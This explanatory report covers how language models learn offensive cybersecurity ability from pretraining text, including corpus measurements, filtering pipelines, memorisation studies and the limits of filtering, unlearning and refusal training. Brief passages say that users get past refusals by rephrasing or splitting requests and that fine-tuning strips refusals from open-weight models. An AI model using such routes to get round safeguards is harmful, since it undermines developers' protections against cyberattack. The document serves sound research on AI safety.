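# How large language models learn offensive cybersecurity from pretraining text, and why this is hard to prevent

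## What pretraining is and what counts as offensive security knowledge

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. People use them to answer questions and write software, but many can also find flaws in software and work out how an intruder would use them. These skills are part of offensive cybersecurity, the practice of breaking into systems, whether as a criminal or as a tester the owner has hired. Developers often did not set out to teach them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 attributes any security skill to general gains in capability, not to targeted training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sees a broader trend of the same kind.

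A model that nobody taught to hack knows how attackers break software largely because people have written down how to do it, and developers train models on what people have written. This does not explain how text becomes ability. "Know" also covers several things here, from remembering a version number to being skilled at debugging, and a developer would have to keep each out of a model in quite different ways.

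### From text to weights

Software first cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A common word such as "password" is usually one token, while the name of an obscure function may be split into five or six. The model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Everything the model retains from training is in these weights, and it has no separate library of documents to draw on.

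Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives the weights most of their shape. The developer feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Pretraining then adjusts the weights to make one quantity small, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines as the cross-entropy loss. For each position in the training text, the loss is

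−log *p*(the token that really came next | the tokens before it),

and the developer averages it over the whole body of text. Suppose a programming guide contains the sentence "Before copying the message, check its length." A network that gave "length" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of about 0.7 at that point (in natural logarithms). One that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6, and training shifts the weights so that "length" becomes likelier after words like these. Nobody has to label the sentence as security advice. The network would incur the same sort of loss on a recipe or a sonnet, but the only way to keep the loss low on text about software flaws is to get better at predicting what people write about software flaws.

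Developers usually pretrain a model on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, which they gather from books, code repositories, web pages and archives, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models among the sources for Claude Opus 5, and reports that it removed duplicates and ran classifiers over the material.

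Pretraining produces what developers call a base model, which only continues text. It may respond to a question with another question, because questions in its training data often follow one another. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as tests for a program it wrote. Developers and outsiders can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

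Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the counts for two openly documented models. SmolLM3 trained on 8 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and 37.5 billion in post-training, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. For Olmo 3, the figures are 5.93 trillion and 45 billion, or about 130 to 1.

The amount of text in each stage is a poor guide to its influence, though, and researchers weigh pretraining and post-training differently. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* relies on evidence that common post-training methods mainly make a model more likely to give a useful answer on its first attempt, without fundamentally expanding what it can reason out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts,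 attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. These views can both be right, because a model gets most of its facts about the world from pretraining text but may owe much of its persistence and accuracy as a programmer to later practice on coding tasks. A model that nobody taught to hack may therefore still have been taught a great deal about programming.

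### A flaw, and the words for it

A small program might do nothing but repeat what a visitor sends. When a visitor sends the word "hello" and states that it is five letters long, the program copies five letters from its memory and returns them. Another visitor could send "hello" and state that it is five hundred letters long. If the programmer never wrote a check, the program returns "hello" followed by the next 495 letters in memory, which might include somebody's password. The programmer can fix this with a single comparison between the stated length and the real one.

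The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break its security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and internal controls. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect the owner did not permit. Here the exploit is just the message with the false length. Exploiting a flaw in real software is seldom this easy. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw that an Anthropic model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and they judge that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

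Finding a flaw and building the exploit are separate abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating them as one, since an attack needs both. A model can be much better at one than the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained well behind the company's Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Heartbleed is a real counterpart to the repeating program. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic. In 2012 OpenSSL's programmers introduced a feature that used a length stated by the other side without checking it. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* describes the same chain as in the toy case, in which a missing check leads to a copy that runs past the end of the data and exposes sensitive information. Until researchers found the flaw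 in the spring of 2014, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The maintainers released a corrected version on 7 April 2014. Heartbleed then became a one-day, a publicly known vulnerability that remains unpatched on some machines, which Carlini and colleagues call an "N-day". A model can train on accounts of a flaw only after the flaw is published, when there may be thousands of them. Before that, the faulty code itself may sit in a public repository for years.

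Heartbleed also has a catalogue number, CVE-2014-0160. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue. Records are short. Heartbleed's, as it appears in *CVE-2014-0160* (2014) on the site of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the product, the affected versions (1.0.1 up to but not including 1.0.1g) and the effect, which is that a remote attacker can read private material from memory.

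An administrator can use that record to learn what to update, and an intruder can use it to learn what to look for. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it is useful for both defence and attack, and so are the models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment for the US Congress, describes attackers who used AI agents to test malicious code against security products, and defenders who use generative AI to detect vulnerabilities in source code. Offensive security knowledge therefore has to be defined by its use, as whatever helps a person or a model find or exploit a vulnerability, rather than by the text alone. Most of the difficulty of prevention comes from how much this definition covers.

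### Facts, procedures and general skill

We can divide offensive security knowledge into three kinds, which overlap in places but differ enough to make the division useful.

Facts are statements of the form "this version has this flaw", such as the Heartbleed record. They are specific, short and arbitrary, in the sense that nobody could work out from general reasoning alone that OpenSSL 1.0.1g fixed the flaw. They would have to read it or examine the code.

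Procedures are ways to recognise and use a whole class of flaw. The flaw in the repeating program belongs to a class listed as *CWE-130*, "Improper Handling of Length Parameter Inconsistency", in a public list of weakness types run by MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE describes the class in terms that are mostly independent of any particular technology but detailed enough to yield specific methods of detection and prevention. Someone who understands the idea will look in any program for places where it accepts a length from outside without checking it.

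General skill is the ability to read unfamiliar code, follow a value from where it enters a program to where it does damage, work out why an attempt failed, and plan the next one. Programmers use the same abilities in work unrelated to security, such as finding out why an invoice prints with the wrong total.

When no one has examined a program before, there are no published facts about its flaws for a model to draw on. The model can use the procedure to decide what to look for and general skill to search for it. Carlini and colleagues tested their model on zero-days because, with a published flaw, it can be difficult to tell whether the model discovered the flaw or remembered it.

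There is some direct evidence that a model can gain factual knowledge of security without a matching gain in practical skill. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compared Nova Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro, on two sets of tasks. One set asked questions about security, such as classes of vulnerability and principles of secure coding. The other consisted of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are hacking-competition puzzles where a contestant must break a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden string. Contestants often publish their solutions, and these CTF write-ups are one way procedures reach the web. Nova Premier clearly did better on the questions, but the evaluation found no matching rise in its ability to carry out attacks. The comparison covers only two models from one company, both now well behind the frontier. It also scored a single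 response per item, which makes it hard to measure a skill that depends on repeated attempts. It does show that a model can score higher on security questions without scoring higher on CTF challenges.

This division matters for filtering. A developer who filters training data runs a classifier or a word list over the text before pretraining. Document filtering removes every flagged document, while token filtering hides only the flagged tokens, or skips training on them, and keeps the rest. Facts are easy to flag because they come with catalogue numbers, product names and version strings, and they cluster in advisories and databases that a developer could list quickly. If a filter catches every copy of an arbitrary fact, the model has no other text to learn it from.

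Procedures are harder to isolate, because a page that teaches programmers to check lengths also teaches what happens when they don't. Some procedures also appear in university courses and in the comments beside a fix. General skill is the hardest to isolate. It comes from millions of pages of ordinary code and conversations about why that code doesn't work, and hardly any of these pages contain a word that a security filter would recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers remove a broad domain of knowledge than when they target a narrower behaviour. For general skill, that domain would be software itself, so developers could remove it only by removing programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

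### What "prevent" can mean

Preventing a model from helping with cyberattacks can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The strictest form of prevention is to keep the model from ever learning the knowledge. Filtering the data before pretraining aims to do this. If it works, the weights hold nothing to extract, and an attacker would have to supply the knowledge from outside. But the developer must decide in advance what the model should not know, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context.

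A developer may instead try to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. The developer specifies a forget set, the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, the knowledge to keep, and trains the model further using both. It is still unclear whether this removes the knowledge or only makes it hard to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current methods as sometimes fragile and liable to side effects on other abilities.

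Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and restrict its use. They train models to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs with separate content filters, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. With these controls, developers can make distinctions that are hard to make in training data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders commonly need, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies ship software, because attackers do that more often. But the model still has the knowledge, and users sometimes get at it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps that look harmless.

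A developer's choice of meaning matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The download doesn't include content filters that run on the company's servers. It does include the effects of refusal training, which are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can undo them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Only the absence of the knowledge would offer much protection for these models, which is why filtering training data and unlearning attract so much interest.

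Filtering a fact out of the pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using it later, because the model can also use in-context information, the material that a user puts in the prompt or that a tool such as a search engine fetches. For example, a model that never saw the Heartbleed record during training can read it if someone pastes it into the prompt. The facts that a filter removes most cleanly are therefore also the easiest for a user to supply. The model still needs general skill to use those facts, but the filter barely affects that skill.

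## Where offensive security text appears in training data

Much of the public text about breaking into software comes from people who want the software fixed. Vendors publish warnings, researchers explain what they found, and teachers write exercises. They put most of it on the open web, where crawlers collect it for training data along with other pages.

### Why people publish flaws

In 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. In response, the US government funded a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC passed reports of flaws to vendors and generally published them only once a fix existed. Researchers complained that vendors left reported flaws unfixed because customers who didn't know about them applied no pressure. In 1993 critics of this system started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could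 post full details of a flaw, even if there was no fix. This practice, which became known as full disclosure, pushed vendors to act, but it also gave intruders instructions while users were still exposed.

The usual compromise today is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, sets a deadline, and publishes once the fix is out or the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has popularized a 90-day deadline since 2014.

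Besides telling defenders what to update, publishing a flaw lets makers of security scanners write a test for it and lets programmers elsewhere check their own code for the same mistake. Attackers seem to use only a small part of the published flaws. VulnCheck, an American company that tracks exploitation, puts the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

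That small part still does harm, and AI may make it easier to use. Google's threat researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to scan patches and exploit critical flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google*). One Google analyst thought attackers might find this easier than discovering zero-days. Keeping advisories secret would not stop them, because anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare the two. It would mainly give administrators less reason to install the new version.

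### What each kind of text carries

Vulnerability records, such as CVE entries and vendors' advisories, are the plainest source of facts, but they rarely explain how to find the flaw. For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) collected security text to train a specialised model. The 194,134 entries they took from the US National Vulnerability Database averaged 310 tokens each.

A patch records the lines a programmer removed and added, and its commit message gives the reason. OpenSSL's patch for Heartbleed, for example, adds a length check, and its message explains that the check was missing. That patch alone teaches a model only about OpenSSL, but thousands of patches, each showing faulty code beside its repair, serve as worked examples of how to recognize and fix flaws. Maintainers sometimes keep the message vague to avoid alerting attackers, which makes a security patch look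 like any other bug fix.

Blog posts and conference papers by researchers contain many procedures. The writer explains why the flaw exists, how they noticed it and often what they tried first without success. CTF write-ups do the same for competition puzzles. The 596 write-ups in the RedSage collection averaged 18,472 tokens, about 60 times the length of a database entry. Because a write-up follows one problem from start to solution, including failed attempts, a model can also learn some general problem-solving skill from it. Textbooks present procedures more systematically. The training corpus for *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), a smaller language model for security work, includes technical books and peer-reviewed papers alongside advisories.

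Public code repositories hold all three kinds of knowledge. Some contain proof-of-concept exploits, which are short programs that show that a flaw is real. Researchers publish them so that others can verify the finding and test their own systems. Other repositories contain testing tools that automate a whole class of technique, along with their manuals. Most repositories have nothing to do with security and, like most threads on question-and-answer sites, contribute only to general skill.

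Some useful text never mentions an attack. Internet standards, for example, describe how programs should exchange messages. The standard for the feature behind the Heartbleed flaw requires programs to discard any message whose stated length is too large, which OpenSSL failed to do. Someone who knows the standard can look for other programs that don't follow it. Suryanto and colleagues included 9,674 standards documents, which contain more than three times as many tokens as their vulnerability records.

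The table gives sizes from the team's collection. The document counts reflect what the team chose to gather, so they don't show how common each kind of text is on the web. The last column is a judgement about what each kind mainly contains.

| Kind of text | Documents | Average tokens | Mainly carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | 194,134 | 310 | Facts |
| Catalogue of weakness types | 1,346 | 1,222 | Procedures |
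| Security news | 13,959 | 1,431 | Facts |
| Computing tutorials | 160,355 | 1,986 | Procedures, general skill |
| Articles on hacking techniques | 1,384 | 13,920 | Procedures |
| CTF write-ups | 596 | 18,472 | Procedures, general skill |
| Internet standards | 9,674 | 20,994 | General skill |

### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a researcher posts about the repeating program described earlier, including the faulty code, an explanation of the missing length check and a corrected version. Whether a model trains on the post depends on processing steps that developers mostly designed for other purposes. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for these steps. Reflection, an American AI company, pretrained Beam, its first open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens.

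A crawler first has to fetch the page. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages, some from commercial suppliers and some from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives large parts of the public web. Extraction software then strips menus and markup. Many extractors also damage or drop code, which would ruin the researcher's post. Reflection wrote its own extractor to preserve code and mathematics.

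The next step is deduplication. Reflection had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies, and a later pass for near-copies cut the tokens in its non-multilingual web text by about half. If other sites had reposted the researcher's account, deduplication would remove most of the copies.

Quality filters, at least the older ones, are the step most likely to remove a technical page. C4, a widely used corpus of cleaned web text, excludes any document that contains a curly bracket, which appears in almost every C or Java program. *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reused most of C4's rules for its own security corpus but dropped that one. Reflection found that another standard set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the technical web text it had decided to keep.

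Filters for language and quality can also remove terse security records. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), which describes a security model called Foundation-Sec-8B, gives the example of a CVE entry for MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. The entry is mostly version numbers and links, and it scored too low on a common language filter to count as English. The report also describes a page on attackers' techniques that failed a well-known quality filter. These single examples show that the filters lose some security text, but not how much.

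The researcher's post is more likely to pass quality filters than the MediaWiki entry. It has full sentences, explains something and doesn't repeat itself, which is roughly what the filters select for. Newer pipelines also use classifiers trained on a language model's judgements of quality. Reflection tested its classifier on a small set of difficult cases that included well-written documents on taboo subjects, presumably because a classifier can mistake a taboo subject for bad writing. A classifier that doesn't make this mistake is unlikely to reject a clear account of a software flaw.

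*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) offers some evidence that cleaning a corpus raises the share of this sort of text. The study separates toxic text from "topical" text, which deals with a harmful subject without promoting harm. Topical text made up 3.44% of raw Common Crawl but 6.81% of C4 and 10.63% of FineWeb, a more recent corpus of cleaned web pages. These figures cover many subjects besides hacking, such as self-harm and misinformation. Some of the rise may also come from filters removing other text, since raw Common Crawl contains more shopping pages. The rise is still consistent with the expectation that quality filters keep well-written text about dangerous subjects.

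Reflection went further and separated technical pages from the rest before filtering. Its classifiers sorted pages into mathematics, code and STEM (science and engineering), and the rest were split by language. Each group then had its own filters. About 19% of the tokens on code pages and 33% of those on STEM pages survived the remaining steps, compared with under 7% for general English pages. The company wanted a model that is good at coding and reasoning, but the same process also makes a careful explanation of a memory error more likely to be kept.

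The last step is to mix the sources and decide how often to repeat them. Reflection used its best general web pages at most about twice. Code, including web pages about code, made up 35% of the training tokens, slightly more than English web text. Each unique token in this category appeared 2.3 times on average. The researcher's post is a tiny addition to about 8.4 trillion tokens of code.

### How much security text there is

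Web corpora have no label for security text, so anyone who wants to measure how much they contain has to build a classifier. Two groups built classifiers for FineWeb to find text for training security models.

Yu and colleagues, at the security company Trend Micro, trained TinyBERT, a small language model, to distinguish their own collection of 674,848 security documents from a random sample of ten times as many FineWeb pages. They then used it to score every page in FineWeb between 0 and 1. To choose a cut-off, they drew 50 pages from each band of scores and asked GPT-4o which were about security. Below a score of 0.003, fewer than half were, so they set the cut-off there. The pages above it came to 15.3 billion tokens.

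Suryanto and colleagues trained a classifier on 4.62 million texts from Reddit, Stack Exchange and an archive of research papers, with labels taken from forum categories, tags and keywords. On a separate test set, it found 90.2% of the security texts, and 93.8% of the texts it flagged were about security. They then ran it on 17.2 trillion tokens of FineWeb, from web crawls between 2013 and 2024. It flagged 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens. That is 0.52% of the corpus by token count, though their paper also gives a figure of 0.77%. The share rose steadily from earlier to later crawls.

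These totals differ by a factor of almost six, probably in large part because the classifiers were trained on different kinds of security text. More than four-fifths of the Primus examples were short vulnerability records, while the RedSage examples were largely forum discussions, which resemble much more of the web. The RedSage total may also include more false positives than its test results suggest. The classifier flagged only about one FineWeb page in 200, so even a low false-positive rate could account for much of the total.

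The classifiers behind both figures covered security in general, including product descriptions, compliance advice and news, so half a percent is probably too high for text about attacks. It is also far too low for all the text that helps a model attack software, because it leaves out most ordinary code and debugging. Overtly criminal material is a different, narrower category. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, hacking accounted for about a third of the toxic text on illegal activities.

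Although they make up only half a percent of the web corpus, the 89.8 billion tokens are more than twice the amount used in all of SmolLM3's post-training. Many of them are repeats, though. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. When Yu and colleagues removed the duplicates from their 15.3 billion tokens, 2.57 billion remained, about a sixth. Training on FineWeb as published therefore repeats many security passages several times.

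### A growing supply

More than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 on 13 November and reports that CVE.ICU, another tracker, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to researchers who search for flaws with AI. Google figures reported by Greig also show a rise, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August.

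The records themselves add little training text. At 310 tokens each, 100,000 of them come to 31 million tokens, or about a millionth of what Beam trained on. What people write about the flaws adds more. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers curated over 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025 and had already reviewed more than 17,800 by mid-August 2026.

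However, a growing share of this material is worthless. Peterson found that the team most often rejected repositories because they contained no exploit code, and that fake exploits written by AI are now common for high-profile flaws. A classifier that judges only writing quality could easily let these fakes through, and a model trained on them might learn false facts about real products. There is therefore less to learn from the new text than its volume suggests.

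Developers can also generate security text. Suryanto and colleagues had a language model turn 28,637 curated documents into about 266,000 conversations, with more than twice as many tokens as the originals. For *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) had experts vet a small collection of documents instead of using large volumes of raw text. They then generated synthetic training data from the collection and trained general models further on it. After all the training stages, the average score on security benchmarks was 13.1 percentage points higher for their 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points higher for their 32-billion-parameter model. Someone can therefore teach a model about security starting from a small, well-chosen set of documents.

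### What developers disclose

Outsiders can measure FineWeb because it is public, but the developers of the strongest models don't publish their corpora. Anthropic lists the kinds of sources it used for Claude Opus 5 but doesn't give their proportions, so nobody can estimate the amount of security text from that list.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives token counts for English web text, multilingual web text, code, STEM and a small remainder. It has no separate category for security, and pages about security would be spread across several of these. Reflection also reports that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, separately from its quality filtering.

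For other models, the best available estimate is extrapolated from FineWeb. If a developer trained on similar web text, roughly half a percent of it would have been security text by the RedSage measure. A developer who made a point of recovering technical pages, as Reflection did, probably included more, unless a safety filter then removed it.

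## How training turns security text into knowledge stored in a model

A security advisory is a short run of tokens in a training corpus of trillions. The model trains on it in a single step, along with a few million tokens about other things, and may never train on the same text again.

### One update on one sentence

For a whole passage, the loss is

L = −Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens),

with one term for each token. Suppose the passage is an invented advisory for an invented mail program: "Larkspur 2.3 does not check the length field, so a remote client can read memory." After "read", the network gives "memory" a probability of 10%, "files" 50%, "email" 30%, and all other tokens together the remaining 10%. The term for "memory" is −ln 0.10, or 2.30.

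The training software then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. These rates of change make up the gradient. The software moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

In a real network, the change spreads across billions of weights. Its effect is easier to follow at the output, where the network gives each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope for a candidate is its current probability, minus 1 if it is the token that came next. The slope is therefore 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 for "memory" and 0.50 for "files". With a step size of 0.5, which is far too large for real training but makes the changes easy to see, the score for "memory" rises by 0.45, while the scores fall by 0.25 for "files", 0.15 for "email" and 0.05 for the rest. The probability of "memory" rises to 17%. The table adds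 two more updates on the same sentence, with rounded figures.

| | "memory" | "files" | "email" | Other | Loss on "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2.30 |
| After one update | 17% | 43% | 29% | 11% | 1.75 |
| After two updates | 27% | 36% | 26% | 10% | 1.29 |
| After three updates | 39% | 30% | 22% | 10% | 0.95 |

"Memory" becomes the most likely continuation only after the third update. A real model usually needs many more updates, because each one is much smaller and the other text in it moves the same weights in other directions.

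The same thing happens at every position in the sentence, but only some tokens can be inferred from the text before them. Nothing about the name "Larkspur" suggests "2.3", so the network can lower the loss on "2.3" only by storing the link between them. "Memory" can be inferred from the unchecked length described in the first half of the sentence. Weights that connect an unchecked length with reading memory lower the loss here and on advisories for any other product with the same mistake. Thousands of passages therefore reinforce that connection, while only text about Larkspur reinforces "2.3".

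Training on long explanations encourages this kind of learning more than training on short records does. A write-up might show forty lines of code and then state which line contains the mistake. A model that can't find the mistake will spread its probability over many lines and have a high loss. But any way of predicting the right token lowers the loss, including shallow ones. Vulnerability records are full of stock phrases such as "allows remote attackers to", which a model can complete from the wording alone, so a low loss on these records is poor evidence that it has learned how the flaws work.

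### How often a fact appears

Whether a model retains a fact in its weights depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. Much of the evidence comes from experiments between 2022 and 2024 on models well behind today's. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. People who could consult background text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

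To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and compared 4.8-billion-parameter models trained with and without them. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the original model already did badly on those. They also found that the number of relevant documents per question was similar across five corpora, so a fact that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others. Adding a moderate amount of web text would therefore probably not help a model learn much more about an obscure vulnerability.

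A later experiment tracked individual facts through training. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the continued pretraining of OLMo, an open model. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After each appearance, the probability of the correct words rose almost immediately, then fell as training continued on other text. If a fact was repeated soon enough, its probability started from a slightly higher level, so the gains could add up.

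The version with 7 billion parameters lost roughly a fifth of its gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. Extrapolating this trend, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would disappear after between 70 billion and just over a trillion further tokens. They infer that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between mentions of a fact beyond which the model never learns it, however long training lasts. The exact figures are uncertain because the team extrapolated from only about six billion tokens of training after the last exposure. They also measured probabilities and didn't check whether the model would give the fact as an answer.

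In this experiment, the 7-billion-parameter version gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. However, a version that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned new facts no faster than one that had trained on 170 billion.

Newer work also finds that repetition helps models learn facts, and that the loss developers use to measure progress can hide differences in how readily models learn them. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of mostly web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. These models had only about 40 million parameters, so today's largest models probably need fewer appearances. Lu and Zhang also compared ordinary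 training with a method that saves computation by rounding numbers more coarsely. Final loss differed by only 2%, but models trained with coarser rounding needed about one and a half times as many appearances to learn the same facts.

The average loss barely reflects rare facts because they make up so few of the tokens. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained further on new documents. Over 100 passes the loss fell and then levelled off, while recall of the new facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. How often a name appeared in the original pretraining data best predicted whether the model ever learned or kept an updated fact about it. A developer therefore can't tell from a smooth loss curve which vulnerabilities a model knows.

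Knowledge well established by the end of pretraining tends to survive later training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a later model in the same family. After further training on chemistry text, the model had forgotten less of the material that was already familiar at the end of pretraining than of other material. If the same holds for security text, a model won't easily forget the best-covered classes of flaw when it is later trained on other subjects.

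### Why varied wording helps

A model can reproduce a text perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as their birthday, university and employer. They pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

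When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model could complete more than 99% of the details given the original text, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five differently worded versions per person, it answered 41% correctly, and this rose to 96.6% when the sentences were also shuffled.

Allen-Zhu and Li then examined the models' internal states to find where in a biography each detail became available. When each person had one fixed biography, the employer's name usually became available only at the words just before it. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, so it failed to recall the employer when a question gave only the person's name. When the biographies varied, the model linked each detail to the person's name. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about others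 who had only one.

Famous vulnerabilities get this kind of variety without anyone planning it. Heartbleed has a catalogue record and a patch, and many people have explained it in news stories, lectures and forum posts. An obscure flaw may have only its catalogue record, which other databases copy word for word. These copies add exposures but no variety. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, identical repeats raised the probabilities faster than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot the repeated text faster, and by the end the two were about level.

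A little evidence on this comes from security text itself. Ovadia and colleagues rewrote their vetted documents in four ways, including paraphrases, teaching material, and questions with answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on all four averaged 62.4 on security benchmarks. The best result with only one kind of rewriting was 60.3, from the paraphrases. The difference is small, but it agrees with the biography results.

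### How much a model can hold

Models probably don't forget obscure vulnerabilities for lack of room. In *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when facts like those in the biographies each appear 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when they appear 100 times. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

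Measured capacity per parameter evidently depends on the experimental set-up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found that the models could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. A related experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only 0.78 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based on the two earlier measurements. In all these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

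A rough calculation suggests that the vulnerability catalogue would fit easily in an 8-billion-parameter model. If each of the 194,134 records in the RedSage collection contains 1,000 bits that a model couldn't have predicted, or about three per token, the whole set comes to 194 million bits. At 1 bit per parameter, that would take up about 2.4% of the model. So lack of room alone doesn't explain why a model would fail to retain an obscure record.

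Competition with other text is a better explanation. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each fact, but only by a factor of three with 300. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks the source of a page, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Most of the web is irrelevant to any particular advisory, so the number of exposures to each advisory probably matters more than the size of the catalogue.

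### Remembering a text and learning a method

Both a remembered exploit and a learned technique help a model predict security text, so good predictions alone can't reveal which of them the model has. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that is good at predicting text of that kind in general. They count as memorised only the information by which the trained model does better than the reference. For one token, and in bits, that is

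log₂ *p*(token | trained model) − log₂ *p*(token | reference model),

or zero if the reference does at least as well.

If the trained model gives "2.3" in the Larkspur advisory a probability of 1/2 and the reference model gives it 1/64, the trained model has memorised five bits about that version number. If both models give "memory" a probability of 1/2, the trained model has memorised nothing about that word. It predicts the word well because it has learned what an unchecked length usually leads to, which Morris and colleagues count as generalisation.

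In Morris and colleagues' experiments on web text, models memorised individual passages until they were full. With more data than that, the models memorised less of each passage and began to predict new text better. One theory the researchers offer is that a full model has to share information between passages to save space. Current models are far past this point. By the 3.6-bit estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 3.6 gigabytes. The researchers give the example of a model this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even allowing for how well text compresses, such a model can't keep most of its training text in its original form.

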